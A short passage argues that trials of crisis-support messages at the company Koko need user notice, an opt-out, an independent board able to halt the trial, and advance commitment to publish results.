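The argument for trials doesn't excuse what people objected to at Koko. A company that wants to compare crisis messages could tell users it is doing so, let them opt out, and give an independent board the power to stop the trial if one group does worse. It should also commit in advance to publishing the results, since otherwise participants would bear the risk while only the company learned from the trial.
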